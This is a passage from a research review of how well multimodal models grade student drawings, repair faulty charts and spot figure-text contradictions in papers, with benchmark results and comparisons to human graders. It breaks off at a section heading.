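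| GLM-4.6V (open) | 62.1% | 60.9% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 53.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B (open) | 51.3% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 51.3% | 53.4% | 31.7 |

A judge that rejected every drawing would score 54%, slightly more than Gemma 3 4B.

The five-point gap between GPT-5 and people is less informative than it looks. The people graded only 160 of the drawings, 40 from each field, while the models graded the full set, so the choice of drawings alone could have moved the people's score by several points. The three people had no special training and followed the same instructions as the models. A physics teacher would probably do better than 82% on physics sketches. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 came fairly close to untrained graders, but not how far it was from a good teacher.

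The score for naming errors is also hard to interpret because the categories overlap. When one person drew the bars for men and women side by side, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected the chart and explained that the bars should have been stacked. But it got no credit because it called this a data accuracy error, and the official label was "inappropriate chart type". People scored only 49 for naming errors in geometry, which suggests that those categories are particularly unclear.

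The models were best at naming errors that show up in one place, such as a bad connection in a physics sketch or a missing step in a flowchart. They did worse when the error lay in the relation between several parts. For example, one problem asked for the forces on a ball at rest, drawn as arrows. Since the ball isn't moving, the forces must cancel out, which fixes the relative lengths of the arrows. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted an answer that had the right forces in roughly the right directions but with the wrong lengths.

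*Sketch2Feedback* (Bansal, 2026) also found that models detect some types of error better than others, though its test was much weaker, with only 40 computer-drawn force diagrams. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, was fairly good at noticing missing forces but never correctly identified a force that pointed the wrong way.

### Strict and lenient graders

Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes:

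| Model | Correct drawings accepted (recall) | Flawed drawings rejected (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 81% |
| o3 | 68% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6V | 51% | 85% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 44% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.2% | 100% |

Most judges were lenient on chart edits, but nine of the 16 models tested on drawings rejected correct ones at a higher rate than they accepted flawed ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B accepted one drawing out of 1,015.

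GPT-5 looks balanced between leniency and strictness only because its errors in different fields cancel out. On charts, it accepted 27% of flawed drawings and rejected 6% of correct ones. On flowcharts, it accepted 6% of flawed drawings and rejected 36% of correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also strict on flowcharts. This may be because flowchart problems prescribe a symbol for every step, so a model has many chances to fault a wobbly shape. In one flowchart, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported two missing steps but also mistook a slightly rotated diamond for a parallelogram. If the drawing had been correct, that mistake might have led the model to reject it.

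A teacher using GPT-5 would therefore need to check mainly its rejections of flowcharts and its acceptances of charts, since most of its mistakes would be among those verdicts.

### What the reference drawing contributes

All 16 models did worse when Su and colleagues withheld the reference. GPT-5 fell from 78.4% to 70.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 77.7% to 66.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73.0% to 59.4%. GPT-5 lost only four points on charts, where the problem lists the data, but nine to twelve points in the other three fields. In physics it scored 64.4%, about 11 points more than a judge that rejected everything would.

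*OmniPhys* (2026), a benchmark of physics problems, already uses a model such as GPT-5.1 or GPT-4o to grade diagrams that other models have drawn. The grader is given the problem, the diagram and sometimes an image that gives context. SketchJudge's error rates may not carry over to this setting, because its physics diagrams are drawn by hand and its models are slightly different, but they are a reason to check a model's grades against human ones before relying on them.

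A reference can also lead a model to reject correct alternatives. Su and colleagues divided the correct drawings into 377 that closely follow the reference and 93 that solve the problem differently. When shown the reference, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 89% of the first group and 60% of the second. GPT-5 accepted 82% and 74%. In physics, Claude accepted 92% of the drawings that followed the reference but only six of the 15 that didn't.

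Reliance on resemblance doesn't explain GPT-5's strictness on flowcharts, however. It accepted 63% of the correct flowcharts that followed the reference and 68% of those that differed from it. In geometry, it accepted 88% of the correct solutions that followed the reference but only 59% of those that differed.

### Expecting the right answer

The drawings in SketchJudge imitate classroom work, while *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,030 drawings, such as number lines and arrays of dots, that American schoolchildren made to answer mathematics problems. Teachers described the drawings and wrote questions and answers about them. The researchers tested 11 models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

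The models did worst on questions about whether the pupil had made a mistake, and some scored barely above chance when the question was yes-or-no. Some tended to report errors that weren't there, while others tended to overlook real ones. Models from the same developer didn't consistently err in the same direction.

Mistakes in the drawings also made the models worse at describing them. Even on plain questions about content, such as how many squares the pupil drew, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower when the work contained an error. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for problem difficulty. They redrew 336 of the answers neatly by hand on a tablet, in case weaker pupils had sent in messier images. The gap then narrowed for three of the four models tested but remained for all four.

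One likely explanation is that the models are biased toward describing correct work. In one case, a pupil drew 12 squares where the right answer was nine, and the model reported nine. Across four models, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of flawed work matched what most pupils with correct answers had drawn. Some of these matches may be coincidence, since correct drawings are the most common kind and a miscount can happen to give the right number. But the pattern fits the earlier cases in which models ignored a backwards arrow or inferred an adder from its labels. This pattern is particularly harmful in grading because the models do worst on the work of pupils who need the most help.

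*CVIF* (2026), a study of how models read geometric figures, suggests that models misread figures because they tend to infer what a figure shows from the text of the problem. The study found that visual details in a model's early layers had less influence in the later ones, where attention was concentrated on the letters that name the points rather than the lines between them. If the text states that AB equals AC, such a model may report two equal sides even when the figure shows unequal ones.

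### Is the problem eyesight or judgment?

When Su and colleagues asked three models to reason step by step before giving a verdict, all three became less accurate, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 35% of the correct drawings instead of 26%, although it also accepted slightly fewer flawed ones. The researchers think the models misread the sketch early on and then built on the mistake. Giving the models a rubric changed accuracy by about a point, raising it for two models and lowering it for Gemini.

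Several other results suggest that perception is only part of the problem. GPT-5 scored 79.1% on drawings made with a stylus or other digital tools and 78.2% on those made on paper, which suggests that messy strokes aren't the main difficulty. When Lucy and colleagues gave their models the teachers' written descriptions along with the images, the models judged mistakes more accurately, but still did worse than they did on other kinds of question without the descriptions. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) examined handwritten physics solutions, which are mostly text and equations. It found that models with better reasoning gave more accurate partial credit, and concluded that reasoning was the main bottleneck.

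Software diagrams allow a cleaner test, because drawing tools can export them as text. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), six open language models graded 92 UML class diagrams from a university exam. A class diagram shows the kinds of object in a program and how they relate, for example that a charging station has one or more charging ports. A program converted each student's file into sentences, so the models graded the diagrams without seeing the images. They scored each diagram on 40 criteria, and the researchers compared these scores with those given by teaching assistants.

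The models agreed with the assistants on 85% to 89% of the criteria. Agreement was 97.5% on whether a class was present, 84.7% on the links between classes and 82.7% on multiplicities, the numbers that state how many objects can take part in a link. Most models were too harsh. Qwen3-80B gave a lower mark than the assistants 5.6 times as often as it gave a higher one. The models had no image to misread, so misreading can't fully explain why connections are harder to grade than components or why models are too strict.

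The assistants' marks are an imperfect standard, since they divided the diagrams among themselves and the study doesn't report how often two of them would disagree. The models' total marks were more reliable than their individual ones because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The best model's total was off by an average of 3.2 points out of 40. That may be accurate enough to follow a class's progress, but a student who wants to know which link is wrong depends on the individual marks.

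### Transcribing automata

If a model could convert a drawing into accurate text, a program could do some of the grading, for example of finite automata. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string of symbols and moves between states, drawn as circles joined by labelled arrows. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. A typical exam question asks for an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Correct answers can differ in layout and number of states, but a standard algorithm can check whether two automata accept exactly the same strings. The text must include every arrow and accepting state, because one omission can change the result.

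In *Text to Automata Diagrams*, Young, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the transcription step on about 190 scanned diagrams from university courses, including finite automata and more complex machines. GPT-4o described each diagram in words, and people corrected the descriptions. GPT-4o then wrote drawing code from each version. For a sample of 20, two evaluators rated how well the resulting diagrams matched the originals, from 1 (a different machine) to 5 (fully consistent).

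Diagrams from the uncorrected descriptions averaged 2.95, roughly the level at which the main states are present but important arrows or accepting states are missing. Diagrams from the corrected descriptions averaged 4.65, so most of the errors came from reading the image rather than writing the code. An algorithm that received the uncorrected descriptions would often grade a different machine from the one the student drew.

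Young and colleagues used a small sample and an old model, GPT-4o, and didn't ask it to judge whether the answers were right. They also found that its descriptions were more accurate when it saw the exam question. But seeing the question could make grading less accurate, because a model that knows what the student should have drawn may report an arrow the student left out, much as the models in Lucy and colleagues' study reported the expected number of squares.

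### A newer model on motion graphs

The most recent evidence comes from *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (Zammel, Soares and colleagues, November 2026), which used four exercises on graphs of motion. In one, the student has to draw the velocity over time of a car that drives forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. The line should start above zero, stay at zero while the car is stopped and then drop below zero.

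The researchers used an image generator to distort a correct graph of this motion, and GPT-5.1 graded 300 of the results. One had broken, branching lines and no clear zero level, but GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10, saying that the flat part lay on the zero line. A flat part at any other height would mean that the car was moving at a steady speed. The average grade across the 300 graphs was 8.16, and at least 16 got less than 6.

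GPT-6 Astra graded another set, in which a program had gradually reshaped the graph for one exercise into the graph for another. In the published examples, it drew the distinctions that GPT-5.1 had missed. It gave no credit for a flat section above the zero line because that represents steady forward motion. It also recognised that a peak on a position graph is a momentary turning point and doesn't show a car standing still for several seconds. The two models were given different images and instructions, so the examples don't measure how much the newer model has improved.

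GPT-6 Astra's partial marks were harder to justify. The rubric required the curvature of one graph to exceed 0.05, but many of the graphs had no numbers on their axes, so the threshold had no definite meaning. The model acknowledged that it couldn't calculate the curvature and still awarded 2.5 points out of 3, though the rubric was at least partly at fault here.

Zammel and colleagues did not compare all the marks with human ones, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the study. They advise teachers to review every grade, including full marks. A teacher who checked only the deductions would have missed the broken graph.

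### Where the evidence is thin

Economics graphs are one of the few other kinds of student drawing on which automated grading has been tested directly. For *Automated Grading of Students' Handwritten Graphs*, Parsaeifard, Hlosta and Bergamin (2025) collected 1,174 graphs from a Swiss distance university. In one task, students had to show how an approaching hurricane affects the market for wooden planks, and a correct graph had to show the demand curve shifting to the right. Small models trained to learn from a few graded examples did better than general vision-language models when there were two possible grades, but the best vision-language models did slightly better when there were three.

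Few of the available results on flowcharts and diagrams of business processes and software measure how well a model judges the image itself. *Unlocking UML Class Diagram Understanding in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that its authors knew of no earlier work that asked models questions about images of class diagrams, let alone asked models to grade them. A systematic review, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), lists several studies that grade diagrams against reference solutions, but as with the exam above, a model may have earned a good score by reading a text version of the diagram instead of the image.

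A judge's instructions can also exclude the most important faults. *One Figure, Every Canvas* (2026) presents a system that rearranges flowcharts to fit different page shapes. In one test, a model checks whether the new version has added or lost content. The prompt tells the model to answer "correct" if the only errors are in connections, logic or arrows. That is reasonable for a test of content, but a flowchart with the cash machine's endless loop would pass.

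Vision-language models are also used to check geometric figures against their problem text, with little measurement of how accurate they are. *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (2026) uses one to compare figures drawn with GeoGebra, a geometry program, with the original problem and written solution, and to decide whether each figure is usable. SketchJudge's geometry results, 78% for GPT-5 with a reference and 68% without, are only a rough guide to the accuracy of such a check. GeoGebra's clean lines should be easier to read than a sketch, but a model that relies on the text may approve an incorrect figure because the text is correct. A program could avoid this risk for many properties by calculating lengths and angles from GeoGebra's coordinates.

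## Do models find faults that nobody has pointed out?

Models often miss faults that nobody has pointed out. In a test from October 2026, the best of seven agents fully repaired 68% of flawed charts when it was told what kind of fault to fix, and 47% when it had to find the faults itself. Faults are much harder to find in whole documents. When six models reviewed complete research papers in November 2026, only about 3% of their reviews identified a known contradiction between a figure and the text.

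### Confirming a fault and finding one

If a model is asked whether the third bar of the bakery's chart matches the sales table, it has only one comparison to make. In unprompted review, it has to choose the comparisons itself, and a long document offers many. A paper with ten figures, each bearing on five statements in the text, has 50 pairs to check. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three steps: choosing a figure that deserves scrutiny, matching some element of it with the claim it bears on, and deciding whether the two agree. A question that states the fault leaves only the last step. ChartJudgeBench doesn't name the faults, but it still narrows the choice by presenting one chart or one pair at a time.

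### Repairing charts with the fault named or hidden

For VisAudit, Liu and colleagues started with 854 charts whose plotting code, data table and written summary agreed. A language model inserted most of the faults by editing the code, and a fixed program cut off axes. This produced 1,900 flawed charts, of which 400 have one fault, 900 have two and 600 have three. The tables and summaries stayed correct. The agent being tested receives the chart, code, table and summary. It can edit and run the code, view the result, and decide when to stop.

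All three tracks use these 1,900 charts, with different instructions:

- **Fault named:** the agent learns what kind of fault the chart has, for example that one plotted value doesn't match the table, but not which value.
- **Fault hidden:** the agent learns only that at least one thing contradicts the table or the summary.
- **Possibly correct:** the agent must first decide whether anything is wrong. This track adds the 300 correct charts.

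The first three columns of results show how often each agent fully repaired the flawed charts, and the last shows how often it left a correct chart's code unchanged.

| Model | Fault named | Fault hidden | Possibly correct | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | 47.4% | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1% | 45.6% | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 30.8% | 32.9% | 61.0% |
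| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.2% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 39.7% | 35.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7% | 36.8% | 41.1% | 32.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1% | 25.1% | 26.4% | 33.0% |

When the agent was not told about the fault, the rate of full repair fell by 10 to 33 points. Also telling the agent that the chart might be correct changed the rate for flawed charts by less than five points in either direction.

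Three of the seven agents edited about two thirds of the correct charts. Some of these edits were harmless. Mistral Large 3 edited 67% of the correct charts but changed a measured property, such as a label or a plotted value, in only 40%. Even so, an agent could do more harm than good where most charts are correct. If ten charts in a set of 100 were flawed, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its measured rates, would fully repair about five of them and change something in about 19 of the 90 correct ones.

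Removing the limit on steps did little to help the models repair charts. Qwen3-VL-235B repaired as many charts with a limit of five steps as with no limit. Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing beyond ten steps, and it made more unwanted changes without a limit.

The tests included none of the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the lighter models in their families, so the results are most relevant to people who want to check many figures cheaply.

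### Strict scoring

A full repair (100% recovery) means that the agent restored every property that the faults changed. Numbers must match almost exactly and text must match word for word, ignoring case and spacing, so an agent fails if it replaces a wrong title with a good paraphrase of the right one. When the faults weren't pointed out, Gemma 4 31B restored an average of 70% of the changed properties but fully repaired only 40% of the charts. However, a chart can count as fully repaired even if the agent damaged something else, and Gemma changed or added some other property in half of its charts.

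The score also combines detection with repair, so an agent that finds a fault but writes the wrong code gets the same result as one that notices nothing. Results from the track that names the fault allow a rough estimate of detection alone. On charts with a single fault, Gemini 3.8 Flash repaired 79.0% when the instruction named the fault and 60.5% when it didn't. If it repairs the faults it finds as often as those it is told about, it found about 77% of the unnamed faults (60.5/79.0). The same calculation gives between 71% and 92% for the other six models. So these agents, which had a correct table and summary to compare against, probably found most single faults.

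The models fully repaired a smaller share of charts when the charts had more faults. When nobody pointed out the faults, Gemini fully repaired 60.5% of charts with one fault, 46.8% with two and 39.7% with three. Qwen3-VL-235B's rates were 53.0%, 23.0% and 17.8%. Some decline is inevitable, because each extra fault is another chance to fail. If Gemini had a 60.5% chance of repairing each fault independently, it would fully repair 37% of charts with two faults and 22% of those with three. Its actual rates were higher, so there is little sign that it stopped after finding one fault.

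### Which faults agents overlook

The effect of not pointing out the fault varied greatly with the type of fault. The next table gives averages across the seven models for charts with a single fault.

| Fault | Repaired when named | Repaired when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong title | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Wrong axis label | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Altered value | 68.2% | 52.9% |
| Axis that cuts off data | 74.6% | 55.7% |
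| Missing data series | 77.9% | 54.6% |
| Missing legend | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Wrong chart type | 37.5% | 31.1% |

A wrong title is easy to find because the agent can compare it with the right one in the summary. A missing legend doesn't contradict anything, so the agent has to infer that readers need one. Qwen3-VL-235B restored 75% of missing legends when told they were missing, but only 15% when it wasn't told. It could probably detect that they were missing, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, detected 95% of missing legends when Rückert and colleagues asked it specifically about legends. By contrast, agents usually failed to repair wrong chart types even when told about the fault.

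When faults were hidden, removing the written summary lowered the full repair rate much more than removing the data table did. Without the summary, Gemma 4 31B's rate fell from 39.7% to 13.1%, and Qwen3-VL-235B's fell from 27.7% to 9.4%. Without the data table, their rates fell to 38.8% and 24.5%.

The benchmark's design explains part of this. Liu and colleagues inserted a wrong title only where the summary stated the right one, and they followed a similar rule for chart types and colours. Without the summary, an agent often can't know what the right title was. The small effect of the table is more surprising, because the table holds the true values. The summaries are typically about 285 words long, so they may repeat many of those values. People who check charts at work seldom have such a full and reliable description of what each chart should show, so the scores without the summary may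 be closer to how well models would perform for them.

Gemma's rate also fell, to 9.4%, when it had no plotting code and had to redraw the chart from scratch. A later section covers how much access to code and data helps.

### Choosing the right inconsistency from a list

Liu and colleagues inserted their faults deliberately, whereas Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, collected mistakes that researchers had made by accident. They searched 18,009 peer reviews of papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. They used only papers that had been rejected or withdrawn without a reply to the reviewers, so that the faults would still be in the public versions. After checking each complaint by hand, they had 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers. Many are mismatches between a figure and the text,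 or between two parts of one figure.

In the main task, the model gets the question "What is the inconsistency in these parts of a scientific paper?" and chooses from four answers. The prompt therefore reveals that something is wrong and includes the right answer. Selch and colleagues varied how much of the paper they gave the model. The last column shows the scores of models given only the question and the answers.

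| Model | Relevant parts | Whole page | Whole paper | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% | not reported |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.4% | 40.9% | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.7% | 44.0% | 35.4% | 36.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only two points higher with the whole paper than with no paper. Guessing should give 25%, but models can pick up clues from the wording of the answers. These clues were a bigger problem in an earlier version with answers in ordinary prose, where Gemini scored 61.2% without the paper. Selch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the answers in a uniform, structured format.

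Having to search more pages may not explain the whole decline from excerpt to full paper. To fit a paper into five images, Selch and colleagues placed several pages side by side in each, which may have made small labels illegible.

Eight researchers correctly answered 77.5% of a sample of questions when given the excerpts and 65.0% when given the full paper. They chose from answers written in prose, and with the full paper they knew which figure or table to examine, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores in the table.

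Models don't need a list of answers to get the better scores. When Selch and colleagues asked models to describe the inconsistency in their own words, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 3 out of 5 in 40% to 62% of cases, depending on which model did the grading. The request still revealed that there was an inconsistency to describe.

### Reviewing a whole paper

One figure in PRISMM-Bench plots the number of successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety rules. A count can't be negative, but some of the error bars extend below zero. Given the figure and four possible answers, InternVL3.5-38B ruled out the other three and picked the right one. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues obtained 48 reviews of the full paper that the figure came from, using six newer models, and none of the reviews identified the problem.

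The paper was one of 31 that they took from PRISMM-Bench, with a median length of 17 pages. The reviewers were three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt asked for a thorough, critical peer review and told the model not to assume that the paper contained an error. Two other models then graded each review, and a diagnosis counted only if both accepted it. The 1,445 reviews divide as follows:

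| What the review does | Share |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the flawed figure | 39.4% |
| Mentions it without raising a concern | 34.2% |
| Raises a concern that the graders didn't accept as the known contradiction | 23.2% |
| Gives an accepted diagnosis | 3.3% |

Of the reviews, 60.6% mention the flawed figure, though not necessarily because the models noticed anything odd about it. When a paper had a similar figure or table nearby with no known fault, the reviews mentioned the flawed one 57.9% of the time and the other 53.6% of the time, a difference well within the uncertainty. For about a quarter of the reviews, the researchers drew a border around the flawed figure, but this had no clear effect on how often the models diagnosed the fault.

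Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses. It gave an accepted diagnosis in 15.3% of its reviews, compared with 0.8% for the other five models combined.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the models did worse than people would. Every fault is in the collection because a human reviewer noted it, but the study doesn't report how many other reviewers of the same papers missed it. Some of the faults are also debatable or minor. For example, many researchers would accept error bars that extend below zero, because the usual symmetrical error bars often do when a count is small.

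### Naming the figure

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tested which kinds of help made a difference. Each model reviewed each paper once under each condition, for a total of 186 reviews per condition.

| What the model received | Accepted diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The paper and the neutral prompt | 4.3% |
| Also an instruction to check every figure and table against its caption and the rest of the paper | 7.0% |
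| Also the name of the flawed figure | 20.4% |
| Both the instruction and the name | 17.2% |
| The instruction and three figures that the model had itself selected | 4.8% |
| The paper's text without its images | 2.2% |

Naming the figure without saying it was flawed made accepted diagnoses almost five times as common. The general instruction to check for contradictions had no clear effect, with an estimated gain of 2.7 points and an interval from −3.2 to +9.1.

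Naming a figure still hints that it may contain a fault. Doing so raised the share of reviews with some concern about the figure from 20% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues didn't try naming a sound figure, so we don't know how often the models would raise concerns about one. Asking about every figure in turn could therefore produce many false alarms.

The models were poor at choosing what to check. In the fifth condition, they ranked the figures and tables by how central they were to the paper's claims, then checked the top three. The top three included the flawed figure in only 34% of cases, which is understandable, since a paper's most important figures aren't necessarily the ones with mistakes. Even when the flawed figure was included, only four of 64 reviews diagnosed the fault. Ranking figures by how likely they are to contain an error might work better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test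 this.

Some contradictions can be found only by looking at the figure. In one paper, the caption says the third of three setups takes text as input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. For the 20 papers with such faults, models given only the text diagnosed none in 120 reviews. They diagnosed 1.7% when given the page images, and 15.8% when the figure was also named.

### Checking the graders

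Two of the researchers audited 100 of the 1,445 reviews without knowing which model had written each or how the graders had marked it. The sample included 20 of the 47 diagnoses that the graders had accepted. The researchers couldn't decide on one of these and confirmed only 10 of the other 19. They didn't jointly confirm any review that the graders had rejected. The graders were therefore too lenient, and the true share of correct diagnoses may be closer to 2% than 3.3%.

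For this reason, Zhang and colleagues ask readers to compare conditions within a run rather than treat the percentages as detection rates. That comparison still assumes that the graders were equally lenient in each condition. The rise from 4.3% to 20.4% depends on this assumption because nobody audited the run in which the figure was named.

A second check gives this some support. Two models that didn't know the right answers read the reviews and noted whether each review claimed that two parts of the paper contradicted each other. Naming the figure raised the share of reviews claiming a contradiction from 22.6% to 44.1%. Adding the consistency instruction raised it to 53.8% but didn't produce more accepted diagnoses, so a model that reports more contradictions after such an instruction hasn't necessarily found more real ones.

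### Errors in text

Models do much better at unprompted review when the errors are in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them. Three of the models that Litvak tested also took part in Zhang and colleagues' study:

| Model | Planted text errors caught | Figure contradictions diagnosed | With the figure named |
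|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 16.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% to 60% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 9.7% | 35.5% |

The comparison is rough. The figure results come from 31 reviews per model and condition. Litvak's models made between 20 and 42 comments on each paper, which gave them many chances to hit one of its ten errors, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Still, the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it, especially for GPT-5.4.

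The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The missing legends in VisAudit were also hard to find, perhaps because an omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong.

Detailed instructions can help models find errors in text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with long, detailed instructions on what to check. With the detailed instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 36.7% to 53.3%. GPT-5.5 found about 61% of the errors either way, perhaps because it made most of these checks without being asked.

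*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found that a much shorter instruction to cross-check numbers and figures also helped. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of 145 planted errors without the instruction and 22.2% with it.

This can be reconciled with the weak effect of the consistency instruction in Zhang and colleagues' study, because most of the errors that Alharbi planted contradicted something in the text, and a doubling from 4.3% would still fall within Zhang and colleagues' interval. On errors that only a figure could reveal, Alharbi's models did no better than Zhang and colleagues' models. There were nine such errors, and neither of Alharbi's models reliably checked any of them against the figure. Supplying the figures lowered the models' overall detection rate but raised the scores they gave the papers.

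### Not looking, misreading or not reporting

In both VisAudit and the study of whole papers, models did better when they were told where to look or what to look for. The gain was proportionally larger for whole papers, where there is far more to search and no trusted summary of what each figure should show.

Models also struggle when they don't have to search for the fault. For 14 of the papers, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the flawed part of the figure next to the sentence it contradicted. Only 15.5% of the answers were accepted as correct diagnoses, compared with 22.6% for the same papers when the models had the full paper and the figure's name. With so few papers, the difference could be chance.

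When a review doesn't mention a wrong arrow, the model may not have examined the arrow, may have misread it, as models often do, or may have read it correctly without connecting it to the caption. It may also have detected the contradiction but omitted it as too minor for a review that also had to cover the paper's contribution, strengths and methods. The review doesn't show which explanation is right. VisAudit largely avoids the last possibility because the agent's whole task is to find and fix faults, but it can't fully separate finding a fault from fixing it.

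A better test would give the same model more help in stages and record when it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on two papers. The model saw the full paper, then the relevant page, then the two conflicting excerpts, and finally the excerpts with a question about how the two were related. It found one contradiction only at the last stage and never found the other. Two papers are too few to show which obstacle is most common.

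Whatever the cause, a review that reports no contradictions is very weak evidence that there are none. Selch and colleagues found that human reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency in 17% of ICLR submissions in 2025. Suppose that 17% of papers contain one, and that a model reports 4.3% of them and never raises a false alarm. After a review that reports nothing, the chance that the paper contains an inconsistency is

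(0.17 × 0.957) / (0.17 × 0.957 + 0.83) = 16.4%

With the 20.4% detection rate that the models reached when they knew which figure to examine, the chance would still be 14.0%.

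## Why do some studies find that model judges agree with people?

Several studies report that model judges agree closely with people, in one case on 94% of questions, but most of these studies set an easier task than deciding whether a chart is correct. Some covered a chart's visible features but not its numbers, and others had the judge compare a written answer with an answer key. Some of the high correlations also come from samples that included very bad charts, which are easy to tell from good ones. These differences help explain why the results seem to conflict with the evidence that models accept many flawed charts and rarely notice a fault that nobody has pointed out.

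### The favourable results

Researchers who test how well models draw charts have thousands of images to grade. *Text2Vis* (Rahman, Laskar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade 1,985 results in five minutes for about $2, and estimates that a person would need 33 hours to do the same work. To check whether they can trust such grades, researchers usually have people grade a sample too.

Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found the closest agreement, in *DEEPCHART*. They asked models to find data in long documents, such as companies' annual reports, and plot it. For each task, Gemini 3 Pro looked at a correct chart and wrote questions whose answer was yes, such as whether the bars are grouped or the labels are legible. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Flash, then answered the same questions about the chart a model had drawn. On 2,339 questions about 180 charts, it agreed with people 94.1% of the time.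 Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.852.

*CHARTANNO* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower task, in which models add labels, arrows and highlights to an existing chart. GPT-5.4 scored the additions from 1 to 5 on several aspects of meaning and design. Three visualization researchers from outside the team scored 600 of the same results. The Spearman correlation between the model's scores and theirs, which measures how similarly two raters rank a set of items, was 0.82 for meaning, 0.84 for design and 0.86 overall.

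Rahman and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, more information. It received the chart, the data table, a question about the data, the model's written answer and the correct answer. People graded a sample of 236 tasks for three of the models that drew charts. Their scores for chart correctness had an average correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's, and the average kappa for the overall pass-or-fail verdict was 0.78.

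### What the judges had to decide

Tang and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to avoid questions about exact values and to ask about trends, rankings, layout and legibility. For the bakery's chart, it might ask whether sales were highest in the fourth quarter and whether they were lowest in the third. If the bar for the third quarter showed 38 cakes instead of 35, the answer to both questions would still be yes.

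The human annotators couldn't have caught this error either, because they too saw only the image and the questions. A judge could agree with them every time and still pass a chart with many wrong numbers.

Tang and colleagues were aware of this and scored the data separately. When Gemini 3 Pro made charts from reports on startup ecosystems, the charts satisfied 74% of the visual questions, but the F1 scores for their data were only 20% for values taken from the reports and 45% for values calculated from those. The F1 scoring is strict because a value must be within 0.01% of the reference, so rounding alone can make it wrong. But some errors were serious. In one case, a model plotted the first entities that a report mentioned instead of the top-ranked ones, a mistake that may not be visible in the image.

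In Chen and colleagues' study, a program checks whether the original data and layout are intact, and GPT-5.4 judges only the annotations. When the instructions stated only what the annotations should convey, Gemini 3 Flash left the underlying chart intact in 73% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 87%, but the judge scored Gemini 3 Flash slightly higher on both meaning and design. Most of Gemini's violations changed the shape of the figure, which is less serious than altering values, but readers could not have detected either kind of violation from the judge's scores.

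The human scores in that study weren't meant to verify data. Each researcher spent about three and a half hours on the 600 results, or 21 seconds per result. In that time, a person could notice an arrow pointing at the wrong bar but could hardly check every bar.

*Text2Vis* comes closer to testing correctness because the judge has the data table. But to pass, a sample also needs code that runs and a correct written answer. People found the written answer correct in only 28% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, so most samples failed regardless of the chart. Much of the agreement between people and the judge (a kappa of 0.78) is therefore about text. A chart also needs only 3.5 out of 5 to pass, which is the rubric's score for charts with "some readability/accuracy issues", so a person and the judge could both pass a chart that they believed contained an error.

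### Marking answers against a key

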